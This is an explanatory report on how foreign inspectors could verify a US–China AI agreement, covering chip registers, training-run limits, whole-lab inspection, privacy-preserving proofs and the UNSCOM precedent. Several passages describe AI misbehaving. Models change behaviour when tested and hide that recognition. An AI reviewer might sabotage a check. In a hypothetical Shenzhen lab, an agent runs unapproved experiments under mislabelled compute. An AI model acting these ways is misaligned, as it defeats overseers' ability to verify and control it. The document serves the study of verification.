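# Foreign auditors in a US–China AI agreement: proposed terms, sovereignty objections and precedents

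## What would foreign auditors be asked to verify, and where do US–China talks stand?

Foreign auditors, or inspectors, are people sent by one party to an agreement, or by an international body, to check on another party's territory that it is complying. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties rely on them. Several proposals would have the United States and China admit each other's inspectors to their AI companies and data centres if the two countries agreed to limit or slow AI development. No such agreement exists. Since September 2026 the two governments have had little more than a dialogue on AI and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

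Suppose the US and China both promise that for one year no company on their soil will train an AI model larger than today's largest. If one country kept the promise while the other broke it, the first would lose a year in a technology that both consider vital to their economies and militaries. Each has a reason to cheat and knows that the other does too. Neither can rely on the other's word, so each would want inspectors. Verification is the general term for checking that another party is keeping an agreement, and how well it can work depends a good deal on what the two sides have promised.

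### What an agreement could limit

Hardware is the most tangible thing auditors could be asked to verify. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, train them on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Analysts count these chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. A hundred thousand H100s, with their servers, networking and cooling, draw about 140 megawatts. A site that uses this much power needs substations and cooling equipment, gives off heat and takes months to build, so it tends to show up in satellite images. It is much harder to tell from the images how many chips are inside or which generation they are. A small site in a converted factory may not stand out.

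An agreement could instead limit training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Their size is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. This can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, so 100,000 of them working at 40% of that speed for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10^26. At the same rate, 25,000 chips would reach that total in 400 days. A government that managed to count its rival's chips would therefore know the most training the rival could have done, but would still know little about which training runs took place.

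It may not even know whether the chips were training anything. The same hardware is also used to answer customers' questions, and the two uses look alike from outside the building. They have also become harder to tell apart from inside, because in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by practising on tasks, much of the computing goes into simply running the model.

Research practices leave the least visible evidence. A company might promise to test each model before release, to wait between generations, or to keep AI systems from designing their own successors, but the evidence of whether it did so is in code, internal messages and the memories of staff. Checking these promises therefore requires access to the inside of the company, which could also expose its secrets. Yet an agreement can hardly ignore research, because better methods reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given level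 of ability. If research continues freely, a fixed cap on training runs restrains less every year.

### How one side can check the other

Inspection regimes usually begin with a declaration, a party's own formal account of its facilities, chips or activities. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but it is useful because it can be shown to be false. If a government declares forty data centres and satellite images show a forty-first, the other side has a specific discrepancy to ask about.

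Arms controllers class satellites as "national technical means", a category that also includes intelligence and other observation that needs no permission from the party observed. Governments use such means with or without a treaty. These methods are well suited to monitoring large construction projects but poorly suited to establishing what a particular cluster of chips did on a given day.

On-site inspection, a physical visit under agreed rules on timing, access and equipment, can go further. Inspectors can count racks, read serial numbers, compare operating logs with the declaration and question engineers. How much they can detect depends on the rules. A routine visit to a declared site, with weeks of notice, catches careless cheats, but a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site where the other party suspects a violation, has some chance of catching careful ones. Hosts dislike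 both, and treaties often make inspections less intrusive through managed access, which lets the host shield sensitive items but requires it to give inspectors enough information to settle their question.

Hardware-based checks would do part of this work, so fewer foreign auditors would need to enter data centres. A chip might report its location or keep a tamper-resistant record of the computations it has run. A sealed device on a data centre's network cables might show whether thousands of chips are exchanging data in the way a large training run requires. But both sides would have to trust the hardware, and each would suspect a back door in anything the other had built.

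Auditors can use any of these methods only if there is a commitment to check compliance against. The US and China have held many meetings in 2026 but have so far made no such commitment.

### From the Beijing summit to the call for pacing

The current talks stem from Donald Trump's state visit to China on 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by a US president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed there to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS). American specialists were cautious. The introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted at Stanford, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

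Reuters reported on 21 July that the dialogue was on the agenda for Xi's return visit in September. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators took the American interest as a sign that Washington feared it was losing the AI race, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further. Any American proposal for inspectors would meet the same suspicion.

Pressure for more than a dialogue came from within the American AI industry. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, which is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Pacing means limiting how fast more capable AI is developed. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, a more modest request than a slowdown. Their request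 leads fairly directly to verification, because a country that cannot check its rival's pace will be reluctant to reduce its own.

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation for frontier companies that included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. It also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*.

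Of the measures on Amodei's list, the waiting period most directly affects the pace of automated research, and it is among the hardest for a rival to check from a distance. That makes it a useful test case for an international version of the plan. Satellites can't show whether a company started using its newest model to develop the next one in week three or week thirteen. A foreign auditor would need to see access logs or work on site.

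### The September texts

American and Chinese officials had already talked about AI before Xi reached Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations. This explains why the two governments used the summit documents both to establish a dialogue and to schedule its "next" session.

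ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to occur "by November 2026", and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for the same purpose, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for artificial intelligence in general, not only for hypothetical machines that outthink people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House maintained both leaders had agreed on the term, but Beijing went on writing "AI", as in *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the deal from the Chinese state news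 agency Xinhua. The difference is harmless in a press release, but a treaty would have to define its subject, and the two governments do not yet use the same term for it.

Nor have they defined an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the American fact sheet does not define the term, although US negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats before the summit. As announced, the channel relies on each government to report its own incidents voluntarily. If one government does not report a model that escaped its operators' control, the other has no agreed right to inspect.

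At the summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though China's one-page statement gave few details.

Within days, both governments had said what they wanted from further talks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. On 28 September the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue the dialogue with Washington and called for a system of AI governance with the United Nations at its centre, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language dispatch *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Neither official was discussing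 inspectors, but their positions affect who could employ them. A UN inspectorate would be the arrangement closest to Guo's position, and it is close to what Kratsios ruled out. The two governments would avoid that dispute if they exchanged teams directly.

### November: Shenzhen and the missing session

The clearest Chinese preview of the November session was *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. People on the Chinese side of the negotiations had told the account that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The post listed three likely directions: common grades of AI risk, including a definition of "major risk"; rules for reporting incidents; and a broader framework in which more countries would have a voice. It did not list inspection. The passage on incidents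 comes closest, because the account wanted deadlines for reports and some way of dealing with a party that fails to make them. Penalising a failure to report would require detecting it, so the two governments would face a verification problem even if they had not planned for one.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent previewed the dialogue for the American side in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would fall far short of letting either country test the other's models. The plans also included no commitment to slow AI development, as a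 second report of the speech, ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), made explicit.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military AI.

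The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he narrowed the commitment to a "major military operation". Both versions appear in the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No joint text has surfaced to show which is right. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

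The promise would be hard to verify in any case. A person would approve a strike, or fail to, within a few seconds inside a command post, probably in wartime. An inspector who examined the software in peacetime could not rule out that the army would change a setting later.

The public record does not show whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and the White House's phrase "by November" is loose enough for the leaders' own conversation to count as the exchange. Yet on 24 November, five days after that conversation, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a comment piece by Gilad Abiri, appeared with a photo caption that still gave the next dialogue as due in November. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced whether the session happened. There is also no public sign that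 anyone raised verification in Shenzhen. Abiri suggested that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system, and common duties of that sort would at least give an auditor a list to check.

### What the two governments have agreed

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for incident alerts, and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. They have not publicly defined what counts as an incident. According to Bessent, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. They have set no limits on chips, training runs or research. None of these arrangements allows foreign inspectors into any site in either country.

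Six American AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported this month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but this is a domestic arrangement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with a deal on tariffs still unfinished.

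## What would inspectors see inside an AI company, and what secrets would they learn?

The most sweeping plan for putting foreign auditors inside AI companies is "whole-lab inspection". AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary dated 5 August, introduced the term about a week after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Inspectors from the US and China would each work on the premises of the other country's frontier AI companies. They could read, but not change, company messages, work logs, code repositories and records of what the chips were doing. They would see roughly what a company's head of information security sees, but could not operate anything.

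The AI Frontiers commentary proposes a slowdown that would not wait for technology that can check compliance without exposing companies' secrets. Sceptics argue that neither country would accept checks that expose those secrets, and that checks which protect them will need years of research. The commentary does not dispute that the protective technology is immature. Its plan instead depends on human inspectors being able to catch violations and on both governments being able to accept the secrets they would lose.

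### What each kind of access would show

Inspectors might enforce a ban on autonomous AI research, in which AI systems improve AI with little human direction. A system would choose an experiment, write the code, run it and use the result to choose the next one. The worry is that each generation of models would build a better one faster than people could check the work.

Models first learn from an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, developers then show the model examples of good answers and have it practise tasks for rewards. Much of a model's skill at programming or operating a computer comes from post-training. A limit on this stage could cap how much a model improves during it or restrict which skills the model may practise.

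Each kind of access would produce different evidence about these two rules.

| Access | Ban on autonomous research | Limit on post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Computing records | Jobs that AI agents started; share of chips running models for internal use | Number, size and length of post-training runs |
| Code repositories | Scripts that let an agent launch training; changes no person reviewed | Training methods, reward rules and practice tasks |
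| Messages and work logs | Who set the agents' goals and who read the results | Which skills managers wanted to improve |
| Staff interviews | Whether people understand and direct the experiments | Why a team chose a particular dataset |
| Presence on site | Whether people really make the approvals that the records show | Staff or machines missing from the declaration |

To police autonomous research, AI Frontiers would have inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing and ask whether they serve research into new capabilities. Inspectors could also limit how long AI agents work unattended and stop them from launching training runs on their own. Starting with the largest jobs is sensible, but it would miss a good deal of research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.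 Developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed would do that much computing in under four days. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, a job of this size would rank near the bottom by computing use.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, as Scher also notes, so a company has to test promising ideas on more chips before relying on them. Inspectors who missed the original experiment might still catch the larger trial because of its size.

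The proposal is to test a model before and after post-training, and to block its release if its improvement exceeds a cap. Inspectors could also look at the training data to see which skills it targets, and allow exceptions for safety training or narrow scientific uses. Reading the data is fairly straightforward, but measuring the improvement is harder because models may behave differently when tested. A result close to the cap would therefore be weak evidence of whether a model had exceeded it. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported in August that frontier models adapted their behaviour to the person they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer showed in their visible reasoning that they had recognised the person.

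AI Frontiers reports that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save their experiment logs, so giving inspectors access might take little more than a set of read-only permissions. No team of people could read all of this material, so the inspectors would direct AI agents to search it, using either the company's own or outside ones they trusted. The company's own agents are an odd choice, since the party under inspection built them. Outside agents have problems too. Scher warns that a reviewing AI might miss violations, be deliberately tricked or even sabotage the check.

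Even with search tools, inspectors would still need to talk to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He said auditors need "access to people, primarily", and an expert to match every role in the development team. A foreign inspectorate would have to find such experts outside its own country's AI companies, or else send those companies' staff to study their competitors.

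Interviews work because large projects have many witnesses, and it is difficult to keep hundreds of people to one false story. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 contributors in OpenAI's list for GPT-4, 529 in Meta's for Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's for Gemini. However, a violator could confine the secret to a small, closely watched group, and automation makes such a group easier to assemble. This weakness matters most for the ban on autonomous research, because the more of the work AI systems do, the fewer people can describe it.

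### A hypothetical inspection in Shenzhen

Suppose an agreement bars AI agents from starting experiments on new capabilities without a person's approval and caps the gains from post-training. A hypothetical laboratory in Shenzhen has 20,000 H100-equivalents and must declare every month how it used them. American inspectors at the site need to check whether the declaration is accurate and complete, and whether the declared uses followed the rules.

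The declaration covers 30 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. According to the laboratory, 70% went to serving customers, 20% to post-training that the agreement allows, and 6% to internal agents that write and test software. The remaining 4% went to "regression tests", which check that a software change has not broken anything.

The inspectors first compare these figures with the log of the system that assigns jobs to chips and with the site's electricity use, and the totals agree. They then sort the jobs by size. The largest are the post-training runs, so the inspectors read the code and data for those, test the model before and after, and find that the gain is within the cap. If they stopped here, they would report full compliance.

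Next, the inspectors run an AI search tool on the small jobs, and it flags the regression tests. Each of the 2,000 tests used eight chips for 36 hours, which is strangely long for a routine test. Together they used 576,000 chip-hours, which accounts for the whole 4%. In the code repository, the inspectors find that every job trained a small model under a slightly different learning rule. Without anyone's approval, an AI agent had written each change, read the results and started the next batch.

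The inspectors ask to interview two engineers separately. A Chinese official sits in, which Scher suggests as a safeguard against misconduct by inspectors, but which also makes a confession less likely. One engineer explains that the jobs were run to find a fault that had made the customers' model unstable. The other mentions that nobody looked at the results for two weeks. A manager then produces a fault report with the right date.

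The inspectors can show that the laboratory mislabelled 4% of its computing and that an agent ran one experiment after another without approval, but not that anyone meant to break the agreement. Whether the experiments count as research into new capabilities depends on how the treaty defines that term, since a learning rule that stabilises one model may also improve the next. The inspectors could ask to review the laboratory's next large training run and check whether it uses the new rule. Such a review is another of the 28 verification mechanisms that Scher lists.

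If the laboratory had run the same 2,000 jobs at an undeclared site, inspectors in Shenzhen would have found nothing. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and only a reliable count of the country's chips would reduce it.

The inspection also exposed trade secrets, because to reach their finding the Americans had to read 2,000 versions of a Chinese company's training method and the results of each.

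### What a visitor could carry away

The damage an inspector could do depends on the kind of secret. Model weights, the numbers a model has learned, are the most valuable thing a company could lose in a single leak, because anyone with them and enough chips can run the model. They are also fairly easy to keep from a visitor. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Nobody can memorise that, so a thief needs a storage device or a network connection, and the host can provide terminals without ports and search people as they leave. Inspectors don't need a copy, because they can test the model on the host's own machines.

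Algorithms are much harder to protect. A training method may come down to a few lines of code or a single sentence about what worked. Learning that an expensive approach failed is also useful, since it saves a rival the cost of trying it. Inspectors can memorise all this, so searching them as they leave won't stop it from getting out. Sending inspectors who couldn't understand what they read wouldn't help, because they couldn't recognise a violation either. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI auditor's memory, unlike a person's, can be wiped.

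A company's logs and messages contain questions, uploaded files and complaints from customers, who have no say in the agreement. Inspectors looking for banned research would seldom need this data, and the host could filter most of it out. But a company could disguise its own research agents as a customer. To rule that out, a person or an automated system would have to check what customers are asking the model to do.

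Military projects are the most awkward to inspect. An inspector who sees how many chips a defence ministry uses, and when, learns something about its plans without reading any documents. Both governments would probably close such projects to foreign inspectors, which would make them an obvious place to hide banned research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, offers a compromise in which more sensitive facilities have more automated checks and admit foreign inspectors to less of the site. This form of managed access would work only if the automated checks were reliable.

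Inspectors would also learn things that are not secrets themselves but would help someone steal secrets, such as how the network is laid out, who has access to the weights and which engineers are unhappy. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists several risks of working with a rival on AI safety, including exposing sensitive information, helping the rival catch up and giving it chances to do harm, for instance by planting back doors. The risk of helping a rival catch up falls mainly on whoever is ahead, because even if two companies open their files on identical terms, the one with better methods gives away more.

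American companies are cautious even with auditors from their own country. Amodei wants to place evaluators inside frontier AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from what the evaluators publish, but it could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves such a right at the outset has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Anthropic would be unlikely to ask for less protection from Chinese evaluators.

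### Could spies take it all anyway?

AI Frontiers counters that whole-lab inspection would reveal little extra, because states can already steal most of what an inspector would see. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. Foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks, or hide spyware in hardware on its way to the data centre. On this view, the secrets of a country that tried to race ahead would soon leak to its rival.

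Magnier (2026) reports in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that witnesses at a June hearing of the House Select Committee on China said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing. A month later, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. Some of the transfer doesn't require spies. In September, Dagher (2026) complained in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms sell training data that ends up in Chinese models. Scher thinks company security is unlikely to hold against a well-resourced state.

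None of this shows that the most valuable secrets have already been stolen. Witnesses who warn Congress about theft are asking for better defences, which would be pointless if there were nothing left to protect. Inspection can also reveal more than theft. An inspector can search the whole repository and require the engineers who wrote the code to explain it. A spy can't question them and gets only what one insider or one break-in can reach, often without the context needed to use it.

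The law also treats thieves and inspectors differently. A company that discovers a theft can fix the security flaw, and its government can prosecute or expel the thief. The thief's government will deny everything, but it takes a risk each time. Inspectors have permission to read the same files month after month, and their government faces no penalty for what they remember.

Another problem with the AI Frontiers reply is that it works only if espionage is good enough to make secrecy worthless but not good enough to make inspection unnecessary. If each government could already see most of what happens inside the other's AI companies, it would also know whether they were keeping the agreement, and inspectors would add little. Inspectors could still be useful if a government couldn't reveal what its spies had found without exposing them, because it could publish an inspector's report instead.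 Stolen files may also arrive too late or too incomplete to prove a violation, but then they may be too late or incomplete to erase a company's lead, which would leave its secrets worth protecting.

The argument is most convincing for algorithms, which tend to spread within months or years whatever companies do, and least convincing for military projects and customer data, where a government may care about a single disclosure. A long agreement would also make a better training method less useful to the country that learns it, as long as both sides keep to the limit. If the agreement collapses, the method immediately becomes valuable, and the inspected country can't undo the disclosure.

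### When inspectors did spy: UNSCOM in Iraq

Governments have a concrete reason to worry that inspectors will gather intelligence. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq obstructed it for years and complained that unfriendly powers were using it for espionage. The espionage was real, according to *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999), a *Washington Post* report that drew on US government employees and classified documents.

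The operation used UNSCOM's video monitoring system, which began in 1993 and eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who installed and maintained the system were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relay stations to intercept microwave signals, and placed some of the stations near important junctions of the Iraqi army's communications. They picked up mostly ordinary military traffic, which had little to do with banned weapons.

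By Gellman's account, Washington did not tell UNSCOM's leader, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler, about the spying, although the CIA informed their American deputy. American officials had considered the risk that discovery would discredit arms inspections, but decided that discovery was unlikely. Ekeus doubted the story because the Iraqis constantly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed any extra antennas. Butler, according to close associates, said that if it was true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers". CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that a White House spokesman acknowledged that the US had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM.

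UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate eavesdropping channel. Newspapers had already reported in January 1999 that the US had used it to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that the information had helped Washington choose targets for air strikes the month before. The Clinton administration replied that UNSCOM had asked for the equipment, and that the same services hid the weapons and guarded the regime. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* said the reports might have "fatally undermined" the commission's credibility. Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, before the reports appeared, but they made it much harder to argue that Iraq should let the same body back in.

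A UN panel then recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, and using monitoring only to carry out Security Council resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. An AI inspectorate would find the staffing advice hard to follow, because few people understand frontier training and most of them work for the companies or governments involved. Baker and colleagues expect a host to trust a third party's inspectors more readily than a rival's, but they also expect a third party to take longer to set up and to lack a major state's intelligence.

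The State Department's spokesman called Iraq a unique case, because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. A US–China agreement would differ from the Iraqi case, since each country would have inspectors on the other's soil and either could expel them if it caught them spying. But the Americans in Iraq spied through a monitoring device that Iraq had agreed to and could examine, rather than relying on what inspectors saw or remembered. Sealed boxes on the network cables of a Chinese or American data centre would raise the same suspicion of spying.

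### Checks that reveal less

Researchers have been looking for ways to answer inspectors' questions without showing them the files. In principle, a company can run an agreed program on its private data and give the other side only the result and evidence that the right program ran on the right data. Lawfare has presented such "privacy-preserving" techniques as a way for the US and China to verify an AI treaty without giving up secrets. As of late 2026, these techniques work for some narrow questions but are still immature for broad ones.

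Confidential computing uses a protected area inside a chip to keep data encrypted to outsiders while processing it, and the chip then signs a statement of which program it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, found that AI chips with this feature did not yet support it across many chips at once, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. This limit rules out certifying a frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips together, but still allows smaller checks. Beijing would also have to rely on an American company's chips, and Washington would worry that a state with physical possession of them could extract their keys.

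One of those smaller checks comes close to the work of a human inspector. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor runs inside the protected area, reads a company's private code and answers true-or-false questions about it. The outside party receives signed answers and never sees the code. In tests that included deliberately wrong codebases, the system distinguished compliant material from non-compliant material. An inspector in Shenzhen could have asked whether any script let an agent start training without a person's approval. A thousand answers contain at most a thousand bits, about as much information as a short sentence, but a clever series of questions could still extract one valuable setting, so the host would want a say in which questions inspectors may ask. The most private version runs only small models, and it is uncertain how well they would cope with a company trying to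 deceive them.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it needs no trusted chip. But proving an entire training run this way is far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a modest image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

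Liang and colleagues, several of them at Peking University, instead prove facts about the finished model. The auditor chooses what to measure and what score is acceptable. The company then commits to its weights by sending a digital fingerprint, which hides them but prevents it from swapping in another model later. The auditor reveals the test questions only after that, so the company can't train the model to suit them. The company runs the test and supplies a proof of the score. On models far smaller than frontier ones, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

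This method works fairly well for checking a limit on post-training, because it can compare a model with an earlier version on questions the auditor has picked. It can't show that the company submitted its best model or how the model was developed. It is almost useless for checking a ban on autonomous research, because a proof about the weights doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent decided how to train them.

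Other designs record the traffic between chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes doing this with network taps, then checking random samples on computers with no outside connection. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice in case they mature. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records a cluster's traffic without relying on a processor both sides would have to trust. A simpler device leaves fewer places to hide an antenna or its digital equivalent, which matters after UNSCOM. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes adding a data centre, verified by both sides, where such checks could run.

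Most of this equipment still has to be built or tested against a determined state. Baker and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that hardware checks could probably be circumvented until research had advanced substantially, while interviews and whistleblower programmes needed little preparation. In Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (August 2026), a developer of such tools was still asking companies and governments which claims they most wanted to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), by researchers from China, the US and elsewhere, also found that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

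Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could use less ambitious safeguards. A company could keep full records and hand over selected ones on request. Scher expects companies to accept this more readily than resident auditors, but it gives weaker evidence. Alternatively, an AI reviewer could read everything and show the inspectors only what it flags. In the Shenzhen case, the inspectors would then have seen the mislabelled jobs and the missing approvals, but not the 2,000 learning rules. They would still have had to trust the reviewer to flag those jobs, and the laboratory would have had to trust it not to send anything else to Washington.

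## How would auditors check chips and data centres, and would they catch a violation?

Inspectors at declared laboratories would miss a secret one, so each government would also want to account for its rival's chips, which come from only a few factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours tracking chips over searching for hidden data centres. Physical inspections could begin at once if the host allowed them, but chips that report their own location need more development.

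Two groups have worked out chip accounting in detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, released the scenario "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026. MIRI's treaty would stop frontier development, possibly for decades, while Plan A would let it continue under a ceiling that Washington and Beijing raise together. The same number of missing chips would therefore do more damage to MIRI's treaty than to Plan A.

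### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP on existing models. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about three times the proposed ceiling. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so monthly visits could not enforce the ban at a large site.

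The draft provides for continuous checks at declared sites, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. If these checks can't give enough assurance, the operator must switch off the chips, and inspectors or other approved methods confirm that they stay off.

The largest cluster that anyone could keep outside this system is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI chose this limit based on how long such a cluster would take to train a model. Running at half their top speed in a fast, low-precision number format, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Their owner could train small models, but training a banned one would take longer than most owners would be willing to wait.

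Every larger cluster of AI chips would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Big data centres could stay where they are and keep their present owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into one of them, and their owners would then use the chips remotely. Each government would submit a register of its chips, giving their location, type, number, serial numbers and the links between them, and would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body. A broken chip would count as working until that body had certified its destruction. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any AI chip factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop production.

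Foreign inspectors would have more power at declared sites than at suspected secret ones. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP could start at a declared site, American and Chinese inspectors there would both have to approve it in writing. At a suspected secret site, the treaty's executive council would first have to order a challenge inspection, and the host would then have 24 hours to grant access. During that time, the other party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

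However, as drafted, the council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China, its first two members, could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled this article, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. A veto would raise suspicion, and the other government could respond by leaving the treaty, but its inspectors would still be unable to enter the site.

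### Plan A's register and audited sites

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises its chip rules. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the summary, also wrote part of *AI 2040* and has recommended grants to organisations building the monitoring equipment, so he is not a neutral judge of how well that equipment would work.

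Under the plan, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They tell designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and both governments send auditors to check compliance. They also compile a register of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", some of which are in other countries. Each side's auditors can visit these sites to check that the monitoring equipment is in place and has not been tampered with.

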